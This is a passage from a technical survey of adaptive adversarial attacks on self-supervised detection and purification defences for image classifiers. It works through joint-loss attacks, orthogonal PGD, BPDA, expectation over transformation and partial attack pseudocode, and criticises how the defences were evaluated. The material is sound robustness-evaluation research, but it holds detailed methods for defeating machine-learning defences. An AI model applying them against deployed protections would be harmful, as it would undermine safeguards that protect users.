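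The same paper contains a real example of the move along $x_1$. Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed a detector based on the finding that attacked images put unusual weight on the last principal components. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the finding on handwritten digits and traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in clean digits and slightly above zero after a typical attack. On CIFAR-10 they found no detectable difference. They then restricted their attack to the leading components, and the detector missed the resulting adversarial examples.

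*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives the corresponding formulas for L-infinity budgets. The defence keeps only an image's largest few wavelet coefficients, which describe patterns of different sizes and positions. Without the defence, an attack can shift the score of a classifier with weights $w$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. With the defence, an attacker who knows only $w$ can shift the score by $\epsilon\,|\mathrm{sgn}(w)^\top P w|$, where $P$ is the projection onto the kept coefficients. An attacker who also knows $P$ can shift it by $\epsilon\|Pw\|_1$, which is at least as large.

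In a test on 3s and 7s with pixel values from $-1$ to 1, an attack with a budget of 0.25 reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy from 98.20% to zero. Marzi and colleagues report that when the defence kept 2% of the coefficients, accuracy fell by about 1% under the attack that ignored the defence and 4% under the one that took it into account. The real benefit is much larger than in the three-dimensional example, but it relies on a task simple enough to solve with about 16 coefficients per image.

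When Marzi and colleagues kept more coefficients, the informed attack did worse than the uninformed one. After the attack, the defence chooses which coefficients to keep, and the perturbation was now changing that choice, so the attacker had computed it for what Marzi and colleagues call the "wrong subspace". They noted that an iterative attack could easily do better.

### A contrastive example

This second illustration uses the contrastive loss with a temperature of 0.2. Two views of an image have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to ten negatives. The loss is

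$$-\log \frac{e^{0.9/0.2}}{e^{0.9/0.2} + 10\,e^{0.1/0.2}} = -\log \frac{90.0}{90.0 + 16.5} \approx 0.17 .$$

If an attack lowers the similarity between the two views to 0.5 and leaves the negatives unchanged, the numerator drops to 12.2 and the loss rises to about 0.86. A purifier can follow the gradient of that loss to make the views similar again.

An attack can also move both views in the same direction, towards the features of another class. Their similarity to each other then stays at 0.9. If their similarities to the negatives also stay at 0.1, the loss is still 0.17 and doesn't reveal the move. Such moves are possible in a feature space with hundreds of dimensions because ten negatives span at most ten of them, and any rotation of the two views that leaves the negatives' directions fixed preserves every similarity in the formula.

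The negatives provide some protection when one of them belongs to the class that the attacker is moving the image towards. If the similarity to that negative rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the loss rises to about 0.43. But a clean image of the new class, compared with the same negatives, would have roughly the same loss. A defender who flagged a loss of 0.43 would therefore also flag clean images whose negatives include their own class, such as a lorry in a batch with another lorry.

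The reverse attack has another gap. Its loss depends on the classifier's features only through the small network that Mao and colleagues added, so a change in the features that does not affect this network's output does not affect the loss, even if it changes the class.

### Moving features towards a chosen image

The contrastive example rotates feature vectors directly, but an attacker can change only pixels, and only slightly. The example therefore matters only if small pixel changes can move an image's features to an ordinary position in another class. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) showed that they can, at least for several standard ImageNet classifiers.

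Their attack takes a source image $x$, which it perturbs, and a guide image $x_g$ from anywhere else in the dataset. With $f_k$ for the network up to layer $k$, it solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|f_k(x + \delta) - f_k(x_g)\|_2^2 \qquad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

This objective contains no class label. Sabour and colleagues mostly used a budget of 10/255 and the last layer before the class scores. On 100 random pairs of images, the network never assigned the perturbed image the source's class, and in 95% of cases it assigned the guide's class. On other networks the figure was 97% to 100%. The perturbed images still looked like the source, with no visible trace of the guide.

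On average, the perturbation cut the distance between the image's features and the guide's to 12% of its original value. In 71 of 100 pairs, the perturbed image had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide. Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the new features were unusual compared with those of natural images near the guide. They fitted a Gaussian model to these natural images and found that the perturbed images fitted it well. A second test, based on the directions to neighbouring points, gave the same result.

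By contrast, the features of images optimised only for a wrong label did not fit the same kind of model around their nearest neighbours. This matters for the premise of self-supervised defences because the attacks behind the published loss histograms also targeted only the label. Such an attack may well leave the features in an unusual place, where a self-supervised loss is high, because nothing in its objective penalises this.

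Sabour and colleagues then repeated the attack on a network with random, untrained weights and got almost the same reduction in distance at the last feature layer. They suggest the weakness may come from the network's structure. If so, replacing labels with a self-supervised task in training would not remove it.

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) later applies feature matching to pre-trained encoders that other people build on. It requires the perturbed image's features to lie within a small distance $\eta$ of those of a chosen "threat image". The objective involves only the encoder, so the attacker does not need the classification head. If the head is linear and $u_j$ and $u_k$ are the weight vectors of two classes, moving the features by up to $\eta$ changes the difference between the two classes' scores by at most $\|u_j - u_k\|\,\eta$. The perturbed image therefore gets the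 same prediction as the threat image whenever the threat image's top class leads every other class by more than this amount.

An exact match would also defeat any detector that used only the same features, since the detector would compute the score of a natural image. The self-supervised losses in purification depend on more than these features, so a feature match does not necessarily satisfy them.

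Sabour and colleagues matched the features of the whole image, whereas a contrastive loss compares the features of random crops. If the crops' features do not also move toward those of the guide image, they spread apart and the loss rises. To keep the loss low, an attacker would have to match the guide image across many random crops at once, which is harder within the same perturbation budget.

A reconstruction loss poses a different difficulty because it compares the decoder's output with the original image's pixels. When Sabour and colleagues converted the features of a perturbed image back into a picture, the result resembled the guide. If a decoder draws a dog from the features of a perturbed car image, the reconstruction error is large. The attacker therefore has to change the class while keeping the features accurate enough to rebuild the original image, which is more like the move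 along $x_1$ than like copying a guide.

The experiments also provide weaker evidence for small images. Sabour and colleagues report that the attack worked on some handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, but for others they had to increase the budget until traces of the guide became visible. SOAP's main tests used those two datasets. The classifiers that Sabour and colleagues attacked had no adversarial training, whereas those in the reverse attack's main experiments did. Feature matching establishes that an image can produce normal-looking features in a network and still be assigned to the wrong class, but it does not show how large a budget an attacker would need against either defence.

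### What the attacker has to achieve

A detector and a purifier can use the same self-supervised loss and still set the attacker different problems. Against a detector, the perturbed image must have the wrong class and an acceptable score:

$$\arg\max_k F(x+\delta)_k \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{L}_s(x+\delta) \le t .$$

Against a purifier, only the final label matters. With $r^*(x+\delta)$ for the correction that the purifier adds, the condition is

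$$\arg\max_k F\big(x+\delta+r^*(x+\delta)\big)_k \neq y .$$

The attack does not constrain the self-supervised loss of $x + \delta$, so the attacker may submit an image with a very large loss, as long as the classifier mislabels the purified version.

The three-dimensional example shows how much these conditions differ. Suppose the defender uses the reconstruction loss as a detector with a threshold of 0.01 and leaves the image unpurified. The classifier still uses $x_3$, so the attacker can move $x_3$ to $-0.1$, where the loss reaches the threshold, and get the rest of the change needed from $x_1$. This requires a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.38, compared with 0.3 without a defence and 0.5 with purification. A threshold of 0.058 or more would not hinder the attacker, because the shortest attack on the undefended classifier would pass the detector.

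Now suppose the defender purifies inputs, and the attacker submits $(-0.1, 0, 0.4)$. Its reconstruction loss is 0.16, so the detector would reject it. The undefended classifier gives it a score of 0.26 and labels it correctly. The purifier sets $x_3$ to zero, which lowers the score to $-0.06$ and makes the label wrong. An attacker who generated perturbations on the undefended classifier and kept only the successful ones would not have tried this input against the purifier.

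Mao and colleagues use the first kind of condition. Their attacker maximises the classification loss while keeping $\mathcal{L}_s$ at or below its usual value on natural images, and they then turn this constrained problem into a weighted sum of the two losses. They acknowledge that if an attack matched the loss of clean images, their defence could not reverse it by lowering the loss further. But they argue that the attacker is in a "lose-lose situation" because it has to divide a fixed budget between two aims, so an attack that keeps the self-supervised loss low must do less damage to the classification.

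In the reconstruction example, there is a trade-off because keeping the loss at zero raises the required distance from 0.3 to 0.5. The size of the trade-off depends on the cost ratio, and it disappears when the classifier uses only directions that the loss does not constrain. A budget of 0.6 in this example would be more than enough to change the class while keeping the loss at zero. Experiments are needed to determine whether 8/255 is also more than enough on a CIFAR-10 image, since this does not follow from the argument that the two aims compete.

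For a purifier, the constraint also restricts the attacker unnecessarily. It excludes inputs like $(-0.1, 0, 0.4)$, which have a high loss before purification and the wrong class after it. Meeting the constraint doesn't guarantee success either. SOAP's steps stay the same size however small the gradient is, so they can change an attacked image whose loss is already low and restore the correct class by chance. To know the final label, an attacker has to include the purifier in the calculation.

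## Why joint-loss attacks looked weak

The researchers who proposed these defences did test attackers who knew about the self-supervised loss. None of those attackers included the purifier in the calculation. They ran a joint-loss attack, which tries to raise the classification loss and lower the self-supervised loss with the same perturbation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}_c(F(x+\delta), y) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_s(x+\delta).$$

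The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the self-supervised loss counts in the attacker's objective. At $\lambda = 0$, the attack is ordinary PGD on the static model. Three teams tried other weights, and each reported that its defence withstood the attack.

### The defenders' own tests

Shi and colleagues wanted to find images with a low self-supervised loss that still fool the classifier. As they increased the weight on that loss, SOAP's accuracy rose with the reconstruction and label-consistency losses and stayed about the same with rotation prediction. They also tried negative weights, where the attacker raises both losses. This weakened the attack on the static model, and accuracy after purification rose as the weight moved further below zero.

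They explain the result for positive weights by saying that the extra term obfuscates the gradient of the cross-entropy. If so, the explanation counts against the test, because the attacker could leave that term out. The experiment then shows only that adding it is a poor way to attack.

Mao and colleagues first considered a formulation closer to the real problem, in which the defender finds the correction $r$ that minimises the self-supervised loss and the attacker then finds the $\delta$ that maximises $\mathcal{L}_c(x+r+\delta, y)$. They set it aside because alternating between a minimum and a maximum can give unstable gradients, citing Athalye and colleagues on obfuscated gradients. But Athalye and colleagues treat such gradients as an obstacle the attacker can work around, and BPDA is one of their methods for doing so.

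In the appendix, the constrained problem has the correction $r$ in both losses, as $\mathcal{L}_c(x_a + r, y)$ and $\mathcal{L}_s(x_a + r)$, where $x_a$ is the attacked image. A few lines later, $r$ appears only in the self-supervised loss, and the final formula does not include it. Mao and colleagues give no reason for removing it, and they describe the resulting attack as "theoretically the optimal adaptive white-box attack".

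The attack ran for 50 steps on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, against two adversarially trained classifiers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Weight $\lambda$ | ResNet-18, no repair | ResNet-18, repaired | Wide-ResNet, no repair | Wide-ResNet, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.40 | 54.59 | 62.30 | 64.64 |
| 0.5 | 53.81 | 55.61 | 63.87 | 65.62 |
| 1 | 55.41 | 56.75 | 65.38 | 66.72 |
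| 2 | 57.81 | 58.67 | 67.87 | 68.58 |
| 4 | 60.80 | 60.81 | 70.60 | 70.55 |
| 6 | 62.62 | 62.07 | 72.32 | 71.43 |
| 8 | 63.81 | 63.16 | 73.52 | 72.75 |
| 10 | 64.58 | 63.68 | 74.42 | 73.19 |

At a weight of 4, the repair made almost no difference to either classifier, and at higher weights it lowered accuracy, so the attacker had disabled the repair. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Mao and colleagues' introduction that even the strongest adversary could not manipulate the signals the repair relies on. But the perturbations had also become less harmful, and the static models were more than eight points more accurate than at weight zero. The repaired classifiers were least accurate at weight zero, which is the ordinary attack, so Mao and colleagues used that attack in the rest of their experiments.

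They also described the gain at weight zero as a lower bound on the benefit of the repair. It is instead an upper bound, because a better attack on the repaired classifier could reduce or remove the gain, as Croce and colleagues later showed.

More steps made little difference. With 500 steps, the ResNet-18 scored 52.23% without the repair and 54.70% with it at a weight of zero, and 59.86% and 60.51% at a weight of 4. Mao and colleagues concluded that the attack had almost converged, and it probably had, but its objective leaves out the repair.

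The third test is in *AID-Purifier* (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021). The defence trains a small network, the discriminator, to tell attacked images from clean ones using the activations of two layers of a frozen classifier. At test time, it changes each image to lower the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image was attacked. The discriminator is trained on "attacked" and "clean" labels, so its loss is not strictly self-supervised, but computing it at test time requires no class label.

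Hwang and colleagues followed Shi and colleagues and subtracted $\lambda$ times the discriminator's loss from the classification loss. They report that purification improved accuracy in every case they evaluated. Even under ordinary attacks, though, it raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a classifier with standard adversarial training only from 51.64% to 52.65%. Croce and colleagues describe the attack as a convex combination, $(1-\mu)\mathcal{L}_c - \mu\mathcal{L}_s$. For $\mu$ below 1 this is the same family of attacks, because dividing by $1-\mu$ gives $\lambda = \mu/(1-\mu)$ and signed gradient steps do not depend on the overall scale of the loss.

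The appendix of *AID-Purifier* does not specify whether the attacker computes the discriminator's loss with the label "clean" or the label "attacked". Subtracting this loss hides the attack if the label is "clean", but makes it more conspicuous if the label is "attacked".

### Must the attacker split the budget?

An attacker who knows the defence can still set the weight on $\mathcal{L}_s$ to zero, so knowing about it can't put them at a disadvantage. If every other weight gives a weaker attack, it follows only that those weights are poor choices. The "lose-lose" argument of Mao and colleagues goes further by assuming that an attacker can account for the repair only by keeping $\mathcal{L}_s$ low.

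Even for an attacker who does want to keep it low, the cost need not be large. A perturbation budget is not a sum of money that the attacker divides between two purchases, since one perturbation can serve both aims. Let $a$ be the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_c$ and $b$ the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_s$, with an angle $\theta$ of less than 90° between them. For a small L2 budget $\epsilon$, the largest possible increase in the classification loss is about $\epsilon\|a\|$. If the attacker must not raise the self-supervised loss, the largest increase is

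$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon,\; b^\top\delta \le 0} a^\top \delta \;=\; \epsilon\,\|a\| \sin\theta .$$

The constraint reduces the increase by less than 5% when $\cos\theta = 0.3$ and by more than half when $\cos\theta = 0.9$. In the three-dimensional reconstruction example, $\sin\theta$ is 0.6 once the attack has begun to change $x_3$, which gives the cost ratio of $1/0.6$ found there.

An ordinary attack raises $\mathcal{L}_s$ whenever $\cos\theta$ is positive, so the histograms in which attacked images have a higher loss don't show whether the constraint weakens the attack a little or a lot. The rising static accuracy in the table doesn't show this either, because it combines the constraint's effect with any effect of poor optimisation. Since gradients change as the attack alters the image, the formula describes only one step of an attack.

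### Is it harder to attack several tasks at once?

Mao and colleagues cite their own earlier paper for the claim that attacking several tasks together is harder than attacking one. In one sense this must be true, because any perturbation that makes two tasks fail also makes the first one fail, so requiring both to fail can never make the attacker's job easier.

Here, though, the attacker wants one task to fail and the other to succeed. Making both fail corresponds to a negative $\lambda$, which Shi and colleagues tried and found weaker. The multi-task claim may well explain that result, but its implications for positive weights are less clear. The claim also does not apply to a purifier, where only the final label counts.

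### Theorem 1 against an attacker who preserves the objective

Mao and colleagues derive Theorem 1 from Fano's inequality. It compares two predictions of the class from the same attacked image $X_a$, one using the network's own answer to the self-supervised task, $Y^{(s)}_a$, and the other using the correct answer, $Y^{(s)}$. Its main assumption is that the correct answer adds information about the class, or $I(Y; Y^{(s)} \mid X_a) > 0$. Under that assumption, using the correct answer raises the upper bound on accuracy and does not reduce the lower bound.

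The proof relies on the network being deterministic, so that $Y^{(s)}_a$ is a function of the attacked image. Now suppose the attacker has preserved the self-supervised objective. The network then answers the self-supervised task correctly on the attacked image, and $Y^{(s)}_a = Y^{(s)}$. The correct answer is therefore also a function of $X_a$, which leaves no uncertainty about it once $X_a$ is known:

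$$I(Y; Y^{(s)} \mid X_a) \;\le\; H(Y^{(s)} \mid X_a) = 0 .$$

The assumption fails for the attacker that the theorem would need to cover. With no extra information, the two upper bounds are equal, so the theorem does not guarantee that the repair helps. This is consistent with the row for a weight of 4, where the repair had almost no effect.

Mao and colleagues reason that an attacker who lowers $\mathcal{L}_s$ is supplying the right self-supervised answer, so accuracy should rise. But the theorem concerns a single attacked image $X_a$, and changing $\lambda$ produces a different one. Depending on how the attacker changed the pixels, the new image may carry less information about its class, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

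Where the assumption holds, the bound is usually too loose to matter. In a hypothetical case with ten equally common classes, $H(Y)$ is 3.32 bits. If the attacked image carries 2.5 bits about the class, Fano's inequality limits accuracy to about 89.5%. Another 0.1 bits from the self-supervised answer would raise the limit to about 91%. A classifier with 54% accuracy is well below both limits.

The argument for the lower bound is that extra information cannot make a prediction less accurate, which is true of an ideal predictor because it can ignore information that doesn't help. But the defence's classifier is a fixed network that receives a changed image, and at weights of 6 and above the change made it less accurate.

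### Faults in the weighted loss

The most serious fault is that the attacker computes $\mathcal{L}_c$ on the image before purification. The objective therefore does not depend on what the purifier does, and the perturbation is still a transfer attack on the purified system, however well PGD maximises the joint loss.

The self-supervised term in a joint-loss attack tries to leave the purifier with nothing to correct, which is more than the attacker needs. Chen and others applied the same reasoning to another defence, which adds corrections to a network's internal activations. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to drive those corrections to zero. Croce and colleagues replied that the defence might still fail when the corrections were not zero. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, an attack that took the corrections into account reduced the defence's accuracy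 from 34.5% to 5.6%.

The other faults also affect attacks on detectors, where the attacker does need a low self-supervised loss. The main one is the fixed weight. In the earlier reconstruction example, the clean input is $(0.5, 0, 0)$, the score is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_3$, and the detector rejects any input with $x_3^2$ above 0.01. An L2 budget of 0.4 is enough to change the label and evade the detector. But if the attacker maximises the drop in the score minus $\lambda x_3^2$, the attack succeeds only when $\lambda$ is between about 3.2 and 4.2, because the detector rejects the result if $\lambda$ is lower and the label stays correct if it is higher.

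If the classifier's weights were ten times larger, its decisions and the geometry would stay the same, but the range of loss weights that work would become 32 to 42. The length of a deep network's gradient similarly varies from image to image, so a loss weight that works on one image can fail on the next. Mao and colleagues used each loss weight for the entire test set, then picked the one that gave the lowest average accuracy.

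For some images, no weight works. In this invented two-class example, the label changes when the classification loss exceeds 0.69, the detector's threshold is 1, and the attacker can choose from only three perturbations.

| Perturbation | $\mathcal{L}_c$ | $\mathcal{L}_s$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 2 | Wrong label, rejected |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | Correct label, accepted |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | Wrong label, accepted |

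Only perturbation C succeeds, but A has a higher joint loss than C for every weight below 0.8, and B has a higher one than C for every weight above 0.6. An attacker who maximises the weighted sum exactly therefore ends up with A or B, whatever the weight. Mao and colleagues derive that sum from the constrained problem by weak duality, which guarantees only a bound, and for neural networks the gap between the bound and the true optimum can be large.

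*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls one result of this "perturbation waste". An attack wastes part of its budget when it pushes one loss well past the point where its condition is met while the other condition remains unmet. In perturbation B, for example, the self-supervised loss is far below the threshold, but the label is still correct.

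They add that the weight $\lambda$ has to suit both the beginning and the end of the search. While the network is confident in the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero, so even a small $\lambda$ can let the self-supervised loss determine the whole step. After the label has changed, the cross-entropy can keep rising without limit, though this no longer helps the attacker.

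Signed steps make such conflicts worse. Suppose the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_c$ at one pixel is 0.010 and that of $\mathcal{L}_s$ is 0.004. The combined gradient is $0.010 - 0.004\lambda$, which is positive at $\lambda = 2$ and negative at $\lambda = 3$. The pixel moves a full step in both cases, but in opposite directions.

### Repairing the attack

The cheapest repair is to choose the weight separately for each image. An evaluator who has already run eight weights can count an image as robust only if all eight attacks failed on it. The resulting accuracy can't be higher than the best single weight gives:

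$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\lambda \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct at } \lambda\}\Big] \;\le\; \min_\lambda \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct at } \lambda\}\big].$$

For the ResNet-18 in the table, the right-hand side is 54.59%. The left-hand side is lower if even one image was classified correctly under the attack at weight zero but misclassified at another weight. The published averages don't show how many such images there were.

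For a detector with threshold $t$, the attacker can also adjust the weight during the search. After each step on the image, the attacker updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(\mathcal{L}_s(x+\delta) - t)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is a small step size. The weight grows while the detector would reject the image and shrinks once it would accept it. This is close to what Mao and colleagues wrote down before they simplified it, since their derivation includes a maximisation over $\lambda_s \ge 0$ for each attacked image.

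Another repair removes the reward for going below the threshold. The attacker replaces the penalty $\lambda\mathcal{L}_s$ with

$$\lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathcal{L}_s(x+\delta) - t\big),$$

which has no gradient when the loss is already acceptable. With a large enough $\lambda$ this behaves like a hard constraint. In the three-perturbation case, the penalised objective is now $1.6 - \lambda$ for A, 0.2 for B and 0.8 for C, so any weight above 0.8 selects C. In a real network the penalty is still awkward to optimise, because the gradient changes abruptly at the threshold.

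Bryniarski and colleagues do without the weight altogether. Their selective attack works on one loss at a time. They describe targeted attacks, and the untargeted equivalent takes each step in the direction

$$u = \begin{cases} a & \text{if the predicted class is still } y, \\ -b & \text{if the predicted class is wrong,} \end{cases}$$

with $a$ and $b$ computed at the current image. After each step, the attacker projects the image back into the budget as in PGD. While the label is correct, all of the step goes towards changing it. Once the label is wrong, all of the step goes towards lowering the self-supervised loss. The relative size of the two gradients no longer matters, because the attacker never adds them together.

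The weakness of selective steps is that each one may undo the last. Lowering $\mathcal{L}_s$ may restore the correct label, and changing the label again may raise $\mathcal{L}_s$. To prevent this, the orthogonal version removes from each step the part that would affect the other loss:

$$u = \begin{cases} a - \dfrac{a^\top b}{\|b\|^2}\, b & \text{if the predicted class is still } y, \\[2ex] -\left(b - \dfrac{a^\top b}{\|a\|^2}\, a\right) & \text{if the predicted class is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

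In the first case $u^\top b = 0$, so a small step raises the classification loss and leaves the self-supervised loss nearly unchanged. In the second case $u^\top a = 0$, and the step lowers the self-supervised loss with little effect on the classification.

In the reconstruction example, the gradient of $x_3^2$ is zero at the clean input, so there is nothing to remove and the attacker follows the classifier's gradient. A first step of length 0.12 lowers $x_1$ by 0.072 and $x_3$ by 0.096. The reconstruction loss is now 0.0092, just inside the threshold, and the score is 0.18. The gradient of the reconstruction loss now lies along $x_3$, so the orthogonal step changes only $x_1$. Moving $x_1$ by another 0.3 brings the score to zero at a total distance of 0.384, very near the smallest possible distance of 0.380. A longer first step would exceed the threshold, but once the label had changed,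 the other kind of step would bring $x_3$ back towards zero and lower $x_1$ just enough to keep the score unchanged.

Read in standard notation, the formula published by Bryniarski and colleagues conflicts with their text. In the first case, it subtracts the projection of $b$ onto $a$ from $a$, which only rescales or reverses $a$, whereas the text states that the step is orthogonal to $b$. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), a paper on training detectors to resist such attacks, prints the projections in the same order. Implementers can check that $u^\top b$ is zero with one line of code, before any signed step or clipping, since both usually disturb the orthogonality.

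Bryniarski and colleagues broke four published detectors with these methods. Orthogonal steps generally did better against two detectors and selective steps against a third. The fourth detector was slow, so they tested only orthogonal steps on it. An evaluator should therefore try both kinds of step. Bryniarski and colleagues also warn against applying the attack blindly, since another defence may need a different way of avoiding perturbation waste.

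These repairs are all designed to find an image that evades a detector, so they are not enough against purification. Against SOAP or the reverse attack, the attacker has to compute $\mathcal{L}_c$ on the purified image and use a gradient that accounts for how the purifier's output changes with the input.

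## Attacking the whole purification pipeline

With $P(x)$ for the purifier's output, the problem for someone attacking the whole defence is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}_c\big(F(P(x+\delta)),\, y\big).$$

This objective has no self-supervised term and no weight to tune, because $\mathcal{L}_s$ affects the prediction only through $P$. PGD can attack it given a usable gradient, but that gradient is hard to obtain because $P$ itself runs many steps of gradient descent. Croce and colleagues dealt with this in various ways for nine defences, including SOAP, the reverse attack and AID-Purifier. In every case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than had been claimed.

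### Differentiating through the purifier

The purified image is the input plus a correction, $P(x) = x + r^*(x)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_c(F(P(x)), y) = \Big(I + \frac{\partial r^*}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} v, \qquad v = \nabla_z \mathcal{L}_c(F(z), y)\Big|_{z = P(x)} .$$

The vector $v$ is an ordinary classifier gradient, computed at the purified image with one forward and one backward pass. The matrix $\partial r^*/\partial x$, which describes how the correction changes with the input, is harder to compute.

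One way to get it is to unroll the purifier, which means treating its $K$ steps as $K$ extra layers of the network and differentiating through all of them. If each step is $z_{k+1} = z_k - \gamma \nabla \mathcal{L}_s(z_k)$, the derivative of the whole purifier is the product

$$(I - \gamma H_{K-1}) \cdots (I - \gamma H_1)(I - \gamma H_0),$$

where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}_s$ at $z_k$.

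In the three-coordinate example, the reconstruction loss is $x_3^2$ and the score is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_3$. With $\gamma = 0.25$, each step halves $x_3$, so five steps reduce it to 1/32 of its original value. The unrolled gradient of the score is $(0.6, 0, 0.025)$, compared with $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ for the classifier alone. An attacker who follows the unrolled gradient moves almost entirely along $x_1$ and changes the label at the smallest possible L2 distance, 0.50.

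Long loops are harder to differentiate through. Athalye and colleagues compare an unrolled optimisation loop to an extremely deep network, whose gradients tend to vanish or explode. If $\gamma H$ has an eigenvalue of 0.5 at every step, the gradient in that direction shrinks by a factor of about $10^{12}$ over 40 steps, and with an eigenvalue of $-0.5$ it grows by a factor of 11 million. Some shrinkage is correct, as with $x_3$, where the purifier does remove the change. But one exploding direction can dominate the gradient. Unrolling also uses a lot of memory, since the program has to store every intermediate step.

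Short purification loops cause fewer problems for an attacker. ATLD+, a defence by Qian and others, repairs an image with a single gradient step. Croce and colleagues made only one change to its code, which let gradients flow through that step, and then attacked it using Auto-PGD with 100 restarts. Under this attack, ATLD+ had a robust accuracy of 12.6%, compared with the 65.07% that Qian and others had reported.

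SOAP takes signed steps, so exact differentiation is almost useless. The sign function has a derivative of zero everywhere except at its jump, so automatic differentiation gives $\partial r^*/\partial x = 0$. Differentiating through the unrolled steps therefore returns $v$, except at pixels that clipping holds at the ends of their range.

That answer is correct for tiny changes but misleading for larger ones. Suppose a purifier takes five signed steps of 0.04 to lower $x_3^2$. Every starting value between $-0.2$ and 0.2 ends within 0.04 of zero. But raising $x_3$ from 0.10 to 0.11 moves the output from $-0.02$ to $-0.01$, exactly as far as the input moved, which wrongly suggests that changing $x_3$ further would keep changing the output.

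### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) avoids differentiating the purifier. Athalye and colleagues run the real defence on the forward pass and replace the part that is hard to differentiate with a differentiable approximation only on the backward pass. When they used the approximation on both passes, the attack was ineffective against one defence and many times weaker against another. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients.

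The usual stand-in for a purifier is the identity function, which amounts to treating the purifier's correction as a constant. The attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient $v$ at the result, and uses $v$ to update the unpurified image.

Athalye and colleagues justify the identity by noting that a purifier's output is close to its input, so its derivative should be close to 1. This doesn't strictly follow, because a purifier that sets a small $x_3$ to zero also returns something close to its input, but its derivative in that direction is 0. In the five-step example above, an L2 attacker using the identity moves along $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, and the label changes at a distance of 0.79 instead of 0.50. An L-infinity attacker is unaffected here, because signed steps use only the sign of each coordinate and the two gradients have the same signs.

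How much a poor stand-in weakens an attack depends on the defence. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-examined BaRT, which applies random image transformations before classification. An earlier evaluation had trained neural networks to imitate those transformations and used the networks as stand-ins. The resulting attack was far weaker than one with exact gradients, and weaker even than one that used the identity as the stand-in for every transformation. One likely reason is that the networks were trained only on untransformed images but received partly transformed ones during the attack.

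*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) similarly found that direct gradients beat BPDA on several purifiers, reducing the robust accuracy of one, DISCO, to 0%. The paper recommends backpropagating through the full defence whenever memory allows. That advice suits purifiers with smooth steps, but for the signed steps in SOAP, the exact gradient is no better than the identity.

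Athalye and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the loop. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the purifier leaves unchanged, so that $P(h(z)) = h(z)$, and then searches over $z$. In the reconstruction example, $h(z) = (z_1, z_2, 0)$ works, and the search leads directly to the move along $x_1$. For a contrastive or label-consistency loss, there is no obvious formula for the images that the purifier leaves unchanged.

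### Averaging over the purifier's path

For SOAP, Croce and colleagues modified BPDA to use more than the final image. The purifier passes through intermediate images $z_0, z_1, \ldots, z_K$ on its way to the result, and the attack averages the classifier's gradient over them:

$$u = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{k \in S} \nabla_z \mathcal{L}_c(F(z), y)\Big|_{z = z_k},$$

where $S$ is the set of steps in the average. Plain BPDA with the identity is the case $S = \{K\}$. Croce and colleagues' intuition is that averaging pushes all the intermediate images towards misclassification.

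This probably helps against SOAP because the endpoint of its search is unstable. A small change in the input can flip the sign of a step at many pixels, or make SOAP choose a different one of its eleven repair budgets. The gradient from one endpoint may then be a poor guide to the next endpoint. Where the search stops matters less if the whole path lies in the wrong class.

Croce and colleagues published their code, but they do not specify in the paper how the eleven searches enter the average. They also give no result for plain BPDA on SOAP, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success came from averaging and how much from running 1,000 iterations.

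### Random purifiers

The reverse attack starts from random noise and compares random crops, so the same image can get a different correction each time. A gradient from one run reflects the crops of that run as well as the image. Expectation over Transformation, or EoT, averages over the defence's random choices $\omega$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\mathcal{L}_c(F(P_\omega(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_c(F(P_\omega(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_c(F(P_{\omega_j}(x)), y).$$

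The sampling error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so 16 runs reduce it to a quarter of its single-run value. EoT combines easily with BPDA, which supplies the gradient for each run.

An evaluator can also fix the random seed, which makes the defence deterministic and EoT unnecessary. This gives the attacker information that the usual threat model withholds, so the result is useful for diagnosis but is not a fair measure of robust accuracy. If a defence looks robust with random seeds but not with a fixed one, its apparent robustness comes from the randomness rather than the repair. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which describes a purifier that minimises expected reconstruction error, fixes the seed in the defence itself. In its evaluation, the attacker knows the seed as part of the white-box threat model.

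### One iteration and what it costs

The following pseudocode combines the techniques in one step of an L-infinity attack.

```
Given: clean image x, label y, current attacked image x_t,
       budget eps, step size alpha, number of random runs m,
       set S of purifier steps to average over

g = 0
repeat m times:                           # EoT; m = 1 if the seed is fixed
    draw new random choices for the defence
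    z_0, ..., z_K = purify(x_t)           # run the real purifier
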